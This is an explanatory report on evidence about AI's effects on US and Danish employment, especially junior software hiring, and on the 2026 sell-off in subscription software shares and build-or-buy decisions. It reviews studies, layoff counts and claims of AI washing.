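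They then repeated the Yale lab's comparison with government survey data. The largest decline within the margin of error was 0.39 per unit of AI time, or about 3.9% in the same occupation. This is more than the 3.6% benchmark, so the data cannot rule out that employers converted every saved hour into fewer jobs. A second comparison, based on work by Bharat Chandar, was even less precise. Its margin of error included a decline of 0.45, against a benchmark of 0.35.

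The 0.39 is a limit, not an estimate of job loss, and the same data are compatible with no displacement. The limit is close to the benchmark, so slightly more precise data might show that employers did not convert all the savings into job cuts. It would take much better data to rule out that they converted half, which would still be a large effect.

The calculation assumes that hours of AI use rise in proportion to an occupation's exposure score. Meng and Chen compared the two across broad occupational groups and found a much weaker relationship. If exposed and less exposed occupations differ less in AI use than the calculation assumes, comparing them reveals less about AI's effects, and the null results rule out even less. Meng and Chen also chose some of their methods after seeing the results.

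Null results are therefore good evidence that AI has not caused mass unemployment so far, but they do not rule out smaller effects on employment.

### Programmers, graduates and freelancers in 2026

Total US employment was still growing in late 2026. PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026) reports that employers added 165,000 jobs in October and that the government raised its figures for August and September by a combined 84,000.

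*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, which found that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report puts white-collar employment at about 31.9 million, 1.5 million below where it would be if growth had continued at its pace from 2005 to 2019. The researchers attribute the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and name interest rates and pandemic overhiring as possible causes alongside AI.

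The fall of 700,000 is more informative than the 1.5 million, because the larger figure assumes that 15 years of growth would otherwise have continued. The report also found that, in industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the broader economy it hardly changed.

In *Class of 2026* (2026), the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, calls the low hiring rate a major cause of young graduates' weak job market. It finds no large job losses from AI in high-tech industries, which employ about a tenth of college-educated workers.

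In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, William Rodgers and Alice Kassens compare several possible causes of rising youth unemployment: weaker demand for labour, rising demand for AI jobs, losses in manufacturing, a smaller foreign-born population and changes in women's federal employment. Higher Ed Dive reports that they linked about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to demand for AI skills. This link is a statistical association between trends that moved together, and it concerns employers looking for different people rather than AI doing young people's work.

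The employment trend for programmers depends on which occupation one counts. IntuitionLabs (2026), an AI company, reports that US programmer employment fell 27.5% between 2023 and 2025. The government counts software developers separately, and Bessen reported that their number reached a record in early 2026. Developers are a far larger occupation, and they gained more jobs than programmers lost. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research finds that employment growth in coding-heavy occupations has slowed but remains positive. Some of the fall in programmer employment may also come from changes in job titles.

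Demand for freelancers fell sooner, because clients can stop buying work without dismissing anyone. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that in the months after ChatGPT's release, Upwork freelancers in the most affected occupations, such as writing and proofreading, saw their monthly jobs fall by about 2% and their earnings by about 5%, relative to other freelancers. On another large platform, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that adverts for writing and coding fell by 21% within eight months, relative to adverts for work that AI was less able to do. Both studies cover only the first chatbots, so the effect of today's agents could be larger. But clients on these platforms mostly buy short, well-defined tasks, which are easier to hand over to AI than a salaried employee's whole job.

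## Studies of firms that adopted AI

Payroll records and household surveys show which occupations are losing young workers, but they seldom show whether the employers use AI. Several newer studies identify firms that adopted AI and track their hiring. Some find that adopters hire fewer people, others find that they hire more, and one finds no difference. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which firms the adopters are compared with.

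### Adopters were already different

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) followed 5,414 multinational firms from January 2021 to June 2025. The firms all already used GitHub to manage their code, and they employ 45 million people, including 38% of US programmers. In January 2023, GitHub began selling large companies a version of its coding assistant, Copilot. By mid-2025, 62% of the firms had bought it.

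Even before Copilot went on sale, the firms that later bought it were larger than other firms, hired more people each month, and had a higher share of technical staff and a lower share of junior staff. Their technical hiring also rose faster in the 2021 boom and fell more steeply in 2022. Conditions then worsened for all firms, and even among those that never bought Copilot, the monthly hiring rate dropped from 2.7% at the start of 2022 to 1.8% at the end of 2024.

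A simple comparison of buyers with other firms can therefore suggest either that AI reduces employment or that it increases it. Relative to other firms, buyers' technical hiring fell by 10% after November 2022, but their technical workforce grew by 6.7%. Both results largely reflect the 2021 boom, because hiring came down from an unusual peak while the people hired at the peak stayed.

### How contract reviews isolate the effect of Copilot

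Raymond and Dillon could not assign Copilot to firms at random, so they looked for what economists call an instrument, a factor that affected when a firm bought Copilot but was unrelated to the firm's hiring plans.

Researchers found that the timing of contract reviews affected when large companies adopted GitHub Copilot. Lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers all have to approve a new tool, and it takes effort to get them together. GitHub's customers already did this at scheduled reviews of their existing contracts, so a review was a convenient time to consider Copilot. The review dates were set before Copilot went on sale, and a firm with a review in early 2023 tended to get Copilot sooner than a similar firm with a later review.

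A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than firms still awaiting review. The reviewed firms' monthly technical hiring was also 7.6% lower. For a firm that used to hire about 55 technical workers a quarter, that is a drop to about 51.

The 7.6% is an average over all the firms that had a review, and for most of them the review made no difference to whether they had Copilot a year later. To estimate the effect on the rest, Raymond and Dillon divide the change in hiring by the change in adoption. Suppose reviews lead 20 of every 100 firms to buy Copilot, and the 100 firms together hire 100 fewer people. If reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, those 20 firms account for the whole reduction, at five people each. With the real data, this method gives a 29% fall in hiring, from about 55 hires a quarter to 39.

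The 29% fall is much less certain than the 7.6% fall. Its margin of error runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%, so the true effect could be zero. The 7.6% fall is statistically significant, though not by a wide margin.

The method fails if reviews affect hiring in some other way, for example because firms set their annual budgets at the same time. But reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and later reviews did not reduce the hiring of accountants. The fall in technical hiring also began only about five months after the review, which fits the gradual introduction of new software better than a budget cut. Firms with early reviews were larger than those with late ones, but allowing for different trends by size and industry barely changed the results.

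### Fewer junior software engineers

Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to estimate how much of each technical role was coding, based on job descriptions from before Copilot's launch. The estimates were 47% for software engineers, 19% for infrastructure engineers and 7% for systems engineers.

Hiring fell among juniors in coding-heavy roles, and this pattern is statistically much clearer than the overall decline. Hiring did not fall more in coding-heavy roles as a whole, or among juniors as a whole. Firms that bought Copilot because of a review hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical recruits started in coding-heavy roles, and the estimates imply that adoption lowers that share to 52%.

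The number of experienced software engineers hired fell by an estimated 15%, but this could be due to chance. Firms became more demanding after a review. The experienced engineers they hired had held their first degree for about 1.3 years longer, and the share with a postgraduate degree was 4.7 percentage points higher. Firms also recruited about 13% fewer experienced engineers from outside, while internal moves into these jobs did not fall. Experienced engineers looking for a new employer therefore had fewer openings too.

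Separations did not rise measurably, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than about 12%. Total technical employment hardly changed in the first year, because even the larger estimate of lost hires is less than 0.2% of a firm's workforce per quarter. Firms advertised 14% fewer technical jobs but took no longer to fill them, which suggests they wanted fewer people and were not struggling to find suitable ones.

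AI could have made it easier to move programming to cheaper countries by helping distant teams understand unfamiliar code. Raymond and Dillon found no sign of a shift to India, the most common offshore location for these firms. The estimated fall in hiring was slightly larger there than in firms' home countries, but the figures are too imprecise to rule out a modest shift in either direction.

Technical hiring across the whole sample fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, coincidentally the same percentage as the estimated effect of adopting Copilot. Copilot accounts for 19% of that decline if only the firms that bought it because of a review cut their hiring, and 51% if every buyer reacted as strongly as they did. About half or more of the decline therefore had other causes, which fits the evidence from unemployment claims that the market for technical workers weakened before ChatGPT.

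The study covers a single tool, and its data end before AI agents were common in large companies. Agents could replace more of the work of junior engineers, or some of the work of experienced ones. Smaller and younger firms might use cheaper programming to expand and hire more people.

The results also can't show what happened to total employment. Some of the people these firms didn't hire may have found work elsewhere, and Ide cites anecdotal reports of graduates joining mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. But firms with Copilot may have taken business from rivals, which then needed fewer staff. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Raymond received a Microsoft research fellowship.

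### American firms that advertised for AI specialists

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) study about 281,000 American firms but have to infer which ones use AI. They count a firm as an adopter if it ever advertised for someone to introduce or run generative AI in its operations. Only 10,433 firms had done so by March 2025, but they employed about 16% of the workers in the data.

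In the May 2026 version of the paper, junior employment at adopters fell by about 9% relative to other firms over six quarters from the start of 2023. Senior employment grew faster at adopters than at other firms, as it had since 2015. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter, and about one fewer junior left, so reduced hiring again explains the decline.

The fall in junior employment was concentrated in occupations highly exposed to AI. A freeze on all junior hiring would not produce that pattern, though a slump in technology jobs might. To test whether higher interest rates were responsible, Hosseini and Lichtinger looked at unexpected changes in monetary policy between 2015 and 2021. After a tightening, junior employment did not fall more at firms that later adopted AI than at other firms. This is only partly reassuring, because rates rose much further in 2022 and 2023 than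 at any time in that period.

The timing is also hard to explain, because junior employment at adopters began to fall in early 2023, before most of them had advertised for AI specialists. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut hiring for work they expected AI to take over, but cannot test this directly. A second comparison avoids the problem by measuring from each firm's first advert for an AI specialist. Junior employment falls by about 8% in the two years after that advert, with no decline beforehand.

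### No measurable effect in Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found no such effect in Denmark. The study surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and customer support, and linked the answers of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged AI use earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but the whole gap existed before ChatGPT's release. Using a chatbot had no measurable effect on earnings, and the estimates rule out an average change of more than 2% in either direction. This was also true for daily users and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

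Early-career employment fell in several of these occupations, as it did in the United States, but early-career workers' share of jobs fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. That share was about 8%, and it fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that employers' encouragement of chatbots could explain at most 0.14 points of the decline.

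The Danish estimates conflict with Hosseini and Lichtinger's result. A 9% fall in junior employment would reduce an 8% share by about 0.7 percentage points, which is twice the largest change consistent with the Danish estimates for a workplace that encourages AI use.

The finding on total hours is weaker evidence against job losses. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put average time savings at only 3%. About 40% of workers at workplaces with no AI policy, tools or training had also tried chatbots, so the difference in time saved between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that didn't was probably smaller than 3%. Even if employers had turned all the saved time into shorter hours or fewer jobs, the study might not have detected it. In fact, 85% of users said they spent the time on other tasks at work.

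### Adopters that hired more

*Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* (Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues, 2026) found that firms with Copilot were 3 to 5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month than similar firms without it. Entry-level hiring accounted for most of the increase. The researchers, who work for the Microsoft subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub, followed about 26,000 firms from 2018 to 2024. Carpanelli told Amor in *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills* that the increase partly reflects the kind of firm that adopts early, and that the hiring result "deserves a fresh look with new data".

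*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) measured AI use by how much 21,559 American firms paid for it through Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment. PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* reports that the heavy spenders paid an average of $33.67 per employee per month in their first three months. Employment at these firms grew by about 10% over the next two years, and entry-level employment by 12%. Firms that spent an average of $2.78 saw no significant change. AI may help firms only when they use it seriously, or firms already set to grow may spend more on it.

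### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Evidence of AI use | Data end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond and Dillon | Copilot licences | June 2025 | About 40% fewer junior software engineers hired |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Adverts for AI specialists | Early 2025 | Junior employment down about 9% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Survey of workers | December 2024 | No measurable change |
| Baird and colleagues | Copilot licences | 2024 | Firms 3 to 5% more likely to hire an engineer each month |
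| Kharazian and colleagues | Payments for AI | February 2026 | Employment up about 10% at heavy spenders |

Every study except the Danish one relies mainly on LinkedIn profiles for its employment figures, so the data source explains little of the difference in their results. Raymond and Dillon disagree with Baird and colleagues even though both teams study Copilot, so the choice of tool doesn't explain their disagreement.

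Those two studies measure different things. Baird and colleagues track whether a firm hired at least one engineer in a given month, which would miss a cut from ten hires a month to six. Raymond and Dillon found that firms hired fewer technical workers, but found no clear change in whether they hired any.

The studies also choose their comparison firms differently. Baird and colleagues compare adopters with firms that look similar in the data but may have had different growth plans. Raymond and Dillon rely on review dates set in advance, which don't depend on such plans, so their result is the most credible evidence of cause and effect. It applies most directly to firms that bought Copilot because a review made it easier. Enthusiastic firms that bought it straight away may have used it to expand, in which case both studies could be right about different firms.

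The Danish study covers a different country, technology and set of occupations. The results may differ because general chatbots replaced less work than coding assistants did. Denmark's labour laws are a less likely explanation, because hiring and dismissing people costs about as little there as in the United States. The Danish estimates for software developers alone are too imprecise to rule out a substantial fall in junior hiring. If employers cut junior hiring because of what they expected from AI, whether or not they used it yet, comparing adopters with non-adopters would also miss the effect.

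Researchers could settle some of this by repeating Raymond and Dillon's method, because software companies also sell AI agents and upgrades at scheduled contract reviews. If junior hiring no longer fell after firms bought newer tools, the Copilot result would look like a temporary reaction.

### Job adverts and the content of jobs

Job adverts can show whether employers change the work as well as the number of workers. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used an AI model to identify the tasks in 9.4 million American adverts from January 2021 to June 2025 and estimate which tasks AI could speed up. The average exposure of advertised jobs to AI rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered.

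From the third quarter of 2023, 52% of the reduction in exposure came from employers advertising fewer of the most exposed jobs and more of others. Another 39.5% came from changes in the tasks listed for the same kind of job, and the rest from both changes happening together. For senior jobs, most of the reduction came from the change in the mix of jobs, whereas the tasks listed for junior jobs also changed substantially. Employers can therefore respond to AI without changing the number of jobs. However, the study doesn't separate firms that use AI from those that don't, and it can't show how much of the shift AI caused.

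Hosseini and Lichtinger found that after ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI could do became less common in adverts for junior jobs at firms that adopted AI, relative to other firms. They found no such decline in adverts for senior jobs. The result for junior jobs is borderline statistically significant.

Firms were adjusting their hiring to AI before ChatGPT. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of job adverts from 2010 to 2018, which found that employers whose work was suited to earlier forms of AI recruited more AI specialists but fewer people overall.

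### Why beginners gain most but lose jobs

In the experiments on customer support and programming, beginners gained more from AI than experienced workers. Employers then need fewer people for the same amount of work, although these gains could also make them want more beginners.

Suppose a software company has 100 simple programming tasks a week and ten junior engineers, who do ten each. AI lets each junior do 12.5, so eight are enough. If senior engineers use AI to do 20 of the tasks themselves, the company needs only six or seven juniors. To keep all ten busy, it would have to give them 125 tasks a week.

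Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that AI could raise demand for juniors if it helps them more than seniors, because juniors could then take over some senior work. The researchers looked for this in job adverts and found no sign that tasks typical of senior jobs were moving into junior ones.

Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior programming is also easier to separate from the rest of the company's work. Someone can specify a small coding task, hand it to an AI system and check the result. Experienced engineers also design systems, coordinate teams and take responsibility for what goes wrong.

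Experiments compare beginners with and without AI, but an employer can compare a beginner with an experienced engineer who also has AI and needs less supervision. Even if AI helps the beginner a lot, the experienced engineer may still be the better hire, especially if the firm cannot recover the cost of training.

Beginners' gains may be more useful in jobs that people can enter without formal qualifications. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, particularly into IT support and office work. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed people. Chatbots may have helped them do unfamiliar work, but starting a new job may also have led them to use chatbots. The survey included only people who already had jobs in the 11 occupations, so it provides little evidence about people who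 tried to enter them and failed.

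## What employers say about layoffs and AI

Employers also explain their staffing decisions in layoff announcements, government filings and surveys. They know things that payroll records don't contain, but they can have reasons to exaggerate AI's role or keep quiet about it.

### Counting layoffs attributed to AI

Most headlines about AI layoffs come from a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Challenger collects US employers' announcements of job cuts and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. It began listing AI as a separate reason in 2023.

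The *Challenger Report July 2026* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) categorizes job cuts by how the employer words the announcement. It counts a 7% staff cut at Visa under AI because Visa attributed the cut to an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work. Montefiore, a hospital system in New York, eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting software from a company that advertises AI tools. The nurses' union said AI was replacing the nurses, but hospital leaders called this misleading. Challenger recorded these cuts as "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

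Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reports 75,321 job cuts announced in November 2026. Employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 of them, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The earlier figures in the table come from Challenger's reports, except the May figure, which comes from a CME Group summary. The August and September figures are the differences between running totals.

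| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The number of job cuts attributed to AI in 2026 is already 2.6 times the 54,836 that *Challenger Report December 2025* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) gives for all of 2025, although total cuts were down by 41%. Part of the increase may come from companies naming AI more openly. Challenger classed 20,219 cuts as "possibly AI" in 2025, but only 12 in the first seven months of 2026. If it had counted those 20,219 as AI, the 2026 figure would be 1.9 times the 2025 figure.

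A few large announcements can make up most of a month's total. In November, Procter & Gamble announced that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product supply jobs by 2030, citing AI as one of several reasons. Challenger counts all the cuts in a multi-year plan when the company announces it, so jobs that will disappear in 2029 can count in November 2026. This plan probably explains much of November's jump. Employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, announced 15,790 cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier. CME Group also points out that some cuts only remove vacant or planned positions, and that others may never happen.

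Job cuts attributed to AI are few compared with normal turnover. Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026) gives government figures of 5.3 million separations in September, including 1.6 million layoffs and discharges. Cuts attributed to AI averaged about 13,000 a month from January to November, equal to 0.8% of September's layoffs and 0.2% of its separations. The monthly peak, in May, was equal to 2.4% of September's layoffs.

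AI's role could be larger than these percentages, because most layoffs never enter Challenger's count. Announced cuts for all reasons averaged 63,000 a month, or about 4% of the layoffs the government counts. Employers also don't have to announce that they are hiring fewer people, which accounts for most of the job losses among young workers. But a large wave of AI layoffs should raise the national layoff rate, which was 1% in October, close to its historic low (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). Job openings rose that month in finance and professional services, where AI can do much of the work.

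### The charge of AI washing

AI washing means blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. Fortune reports that Oxford Economics, a research firm, suspects some companies of using AI to present layoffs as good news when the real cause is something else, such as past overhiring. Investors may welcome a company that seems to be getting more efficient but worry about one that admits to weak sales.

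Layoffs at Block, a payments company, show how hard it can be to separate AI from other causes. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) lists Block's 4,000 job cuts among large layoffs in early 2026. Companies attributed almost all of these layoffs mainly to AI. But Block had grown from under 4,000 employees in 2019 to about 13,000 in 2023, so it might have cut staff without AI.

Some companies may also prefer blaming AI to criticising government policy. Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* describes economists' doubts about the 2025 figures, in which employers attributed more than 54,000 layoffs to AI and fewer than 8,000 to tariffs.

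A company that spends heavily on AI may cut staff to pay for it, even if AI does none of the work those employees did. Such layoffs result from AI investment, but they are not displacement.

Companies can also have reasons to hide AI's role. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, says naming AI can win over investors but drive away current and prospective employees. He expects companies to word their announcements more carefully as regulation takes shape, which would make the count less informative. In a survey by the consultancy Mercer, cited by Quartz, the share of employees concerned about losing their jobs to AI rose from 28% in 2024 to 40% in the 2026 report.

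Employers in New York must notify the state of mass layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Employers who tick it must name the technology. In about a year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box, according to The National Law Review. Nationally, employers attributed about 4.5% of announced job cuts in 2025 to AI. If the same share of New York's companies had done so, about seven would have ticked the box.

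This suggests that some companies either exaggerate AI's role in public or avoid admitting it to the state, but the form cannot show which. The expected number could also be lower than seven, because a few large companies account for many of the cuts attributed to AI. Most of the period came before announcements of such cuts surged in spring 2026.

Readers can also check a company's explanation by asking whether it has an AI system that can do the work. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* reports that, according to the market research firm Forrester, many companies announcing AI layoffs do not have a mature, tested application ready to fill the roles. At those companies, replacement by AI is unlikely to explain the immediate cuts, although they may be betting that the technology will be ready soon.

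Some layoff announcements that cite AI may be accurate, despite the accusation of AI washing. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that Goldman Sachs analysts see a real effect on jobs in fields such as customer service, marketing and graphic design. In August they described the effect as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers.

### Klarna, Salesforce and Amazon

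In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna had also stopped most hiring. Its workforce shrank from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 at the end of 2024, largely because it did not replace people who left.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service. The company began recruiting so that customers could always reach a person. But it kept using its AI assistant for routine requests, and later that year it estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Many of Klarna's agents worked for contractors, so the company's own headcount does not show how many agents lost work or returned.

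Marc Benioff, chief executive of the customer-management software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that it had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) cites a CNBC report whose headline described this as 4,000 layoffs and quoted Benioff's explanation, "because I need less heads". Salesforce said it had stopped replacing support engineers who left and had moved hundreds of employees to other departments, so it dismissed fewer people than the number of support jobs it cut. AI could still have displaced the work, because Salesforce also said it had fewer support cases for people to handle.

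Amazon's explanations have varied. In October 2025, after the company announced 14,000 corporate job cuts, chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that the reason was culture, and not really money or AI, at least for now. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* includes a further 16,000 cuts at Amazon in its list for early 2026. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reports that Amazon was among the companies that did not tick New York's automation box. AI may have become a bigger factor between the two rounds, but outsiders cannot tell from these statements how many jobs it replaced.

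### What executives report in surveys

Surveys can include companies that never announce layoffs. Ivan Yotzov and co-authors surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta working paper. According to SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026), more than 90% of the executives reported no effect of AI on their firm's employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on labour productivity.

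On average, the executives expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7% over the next three years, as The Irish Times (2026) also reports. That is seven jobs at a company with 1,000 employees. In the United States, about 3% of employees leave their jobs in a typical month, so an average company could make this reduction by not replacing the people who leave in about a week.

Built In reports a very different result from another survey, in which 60% of more than 1,000 executives said they had reduced headcount in anticipation of savings from AI. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. An executive who left two positions vacant because AI might soon do the work could answer yes and still report that AI itself had not affected employment. The 60% figure also doesn't show how large the cuts were, since a company that removed one job counts the same as one that removed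 a hundred.

*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) tested whether employers act on what they expect from AI. The researchers gave some employers information about automation and asked about their plans, including whether they would adopt AI tools for tax work. The information raised plans to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points. The researchers then tracked job adverts from April to August 2025 and found no effect on them, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.19 percentage points to a rise of 0.50.

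This is limited evidence against Hosseini and Lichtinger's proposed explanation for the early fall in junior employment, that employers stop hiring as soon as they expect more automation. Five months may be too short for a company to change its staffing plans, and technology companies may react faster than firms that do tax work.

### Estimates of jobs created by AI

The Economist estimated in September 2026 that AI had created about a million US jobs since mid-2023, while employers had blamed it for about 200,000 layoffs. The Economist based the first figure on employment trends in AI-related occupations and on hiring for AI infrastructure, according to SmarterArticles. Most of the new jobs were in data-centre construction, manufacturing, technical work and new professional roles in AI.

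The comparison does not mean that AI has created five jobs for every one it has destroyed. The Economist itself cautioned that AI was not responsible for all of the million jobs. Without the data centres, some of the technicians and construction workers would have found similar work on other projects, and much of the construction work ends when the buildings are finished. The figure for layoffs comes from employers' explanations, so it is too high if companies wrongly blame AI and too low if they hide its role.

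Employers' hiring plans are also a poor measure of new AI jobs. US employers announced plans to hire 678,188 people in the first 11 months of 2026, 36% more than a year earlier, but about 72% of the positions were seasonal. To estimate AI's net effect on jobs, researchers would also have to subtract the positions that companies never advertised because of AI, which neither hiring plans nor layoff announcements include.

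## Is AI displacing subscription software? Share prices, accounts and purchases

Software vendors that charge per seat can lose revenue when customers employ fewer office workers. Customers could use coding agents to build their own tools instead of paying for a subscription. AI companies also threaten vendors by placing their agents between users and software. A salesperson who asks ChatGPT to update a client's record may never open the program that stores it.

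These threats would reduce vendors' revenue in different ways. A customer that builds its own tool cancels a subscription or never buys one. A customer with fewer staff may keep the software but renew for fewer seats. If people work through an AI agent, the vendor may keep every customer but have to accept a lower price. Investors reacted to these threats in early 2026, before there was much evidence of how large the losses would be.

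### The sell-off of early 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work. Software shares then fell steeply and reached their lows in February. Commentators called the fall the "SaaSpocalypse", and some predicted that companies would soon build most of the software they had been renting.

The size of the fall depends on the dates measured. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) reports that the S&P Software & Services Index fell about 25% in the first quarter. But the Bloomberg article it cites for this figure appeared on 4 February, so the figure cannot cover the whole quarter.

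Later that month, investors turned their attention to companies that look after old computer systems. Anthropic had publicised the use of its agents to modernise programs in COBOL, a decades-old language that some banks and insurers still depend on. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, designed a comparison of share prices around 24 February for eight companies that service or modernise old systems and 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that may rely on them. Cheaper modernisation could cut revenue for the first group and costs for the second, so their share prices should react differently.

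Gong's comparison cannot measure the wider software sell-off. Gong compares each company with seven other technology companies, including Salesforce and Snowflake, so a fall that hit all software companies equally would cancel out. Gong also chose 24 February partly because share prices diverged most around that date, which can make the effect look larger than it would on a date chosen in advance.

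Software shares later recovered and then fell again. By December, investors were treating vendors very differently. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Salesforce's shares fell by more than 10% after the company published its results on 2 December. *Snowflake's shares surge as strong revenue growth and guidance outweigh earnings miss* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that shares in Snowflake, a data company, jumped the same evening.

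### What a fall in share prices can show

A share price depends on the profits investors expect over many years. For a company whose profit grows at a constant rate, a simple version of the calculation is:

Value = next year's profit / (required return − growth rate)

Suppose investors expect a software vendor to earn $100 million next year and its profit to grow by 4% a year after that, and they want an annual return of 10%. The company is then worth about $1,667 million. If they come to expect growth of only 2%, its value falls by 25% to $1,250 million, even though next year's expected profit is unchanged.

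The value would fall by just as much if investors still expected 4% growth but wanted a 12% return because the future looked riskier. A steep fall in the share price alone therefore doesn't show whether investors expected AI to take business from software vendors or had only become less sure that it wouldn't.

Share prices do show when investors change their minds. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) sorted companies by whether their shares tended to rise or fall in weeks when AI use grew quickly. It measured AI use with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of worldwide AI use. In the five days around major releases by the leading AI companies, the shares most positively linked to AI use beat the most negatively linked by 1.7%. After adjustment for other known patterns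 in share returns, the gap was 0.9% and only borderline significant.

This suggests that investors revise their expectations when a new model appears. But the gap between the two groups persisted outside release weeks, at about 0.34% a week, so news about models doesn't explain all of it. Some of the gap may be a reward for holding riskier shares. The industries with the most negative links to AI use were health and non-durable goods, such as food, rather than software, even though the data run to April 2026 and include the sell-off.

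### Should a customer build or buy?

Whether customers leave their vendors depends on what the alternative costs. *The Customer Is the Builder* lists the costs on each side over the period for which the customer needs the software. Building is cheaper when:

writing + verification + moving data + hosting + maintenance + expected failure < subscription + integration + administration + lock-in

Integration means connecting the software to the customer's other systems. Lock-in is the cost of being tied to one vendor, for example because the customer's data would be hard to move. The expected cost of failure is the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do.

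The figures below are hypothetical. A department of 50 people needs a project-tracking tool for three years, and a vendor charges $30 per person per month.

| Buying | Cost over three years | Building with AI agents | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $54,000 | Writing the software | $8,000 |
| Integration | $5,000 | Verification | $12,000 |
| Administration | $9,000 | Moving data | $4,000 |
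| Lock-in | $4,000 | Hosting | $6,000 |
| | | Maintenance | $24,000 |
| | | Expected failure | $5,000 |
| Total | $72,000 | Total | $59,000 |

Building saves the department $13,000. If writing the software without AI would have cost $80,000, building would have cost $131,000 in total, and the department would have bought the subscription. AI changed the decision by making one item, writing the code, much cheaper. Further progress in writing code would save at most another $8,000, because most of the remaining cost is for checking the tool and keeping it running.

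The expected cost of failure assumes a 5% chance of losing $100,000. If the tool ran payroll and a failure would cost $1 million, the expected cost would rise to $50,000 and the total to $104,000. The company should then buy, even though writing the code with AI would cost the same as before.

The formula leaves out things that are hard to price, such as convenience, trust and control over the tool. The result also depends on who builds it, because a team that knows its own work well can specify the tool and spot wrong answers more cheaply than a team that has to hire someone to do so.

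### Simple tools and critical systems

Klotz argues that talk of a SaaSpocalypse is exaggerated for most business software. By a common rule of thumb, operation, maintenance and later changes make up 60 to 80% of a program's lifetime cost. Even if development were free, a company building its own program would save only 20 to 40% of that cost. Vendors can also use coding agents, and they spread their costs over many customers.

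Klotz sorts business software into four types and recommends a starting point for each.

| Type of software | Examples | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Simple utilities | Internal tools, basic reports | Build |
| Custom software that sets a company apart | Customer-facing features, its own analytics | Consider building first |
| Standard software in regulated fields | Health records, financial reporting | Buy from a certified vendor |
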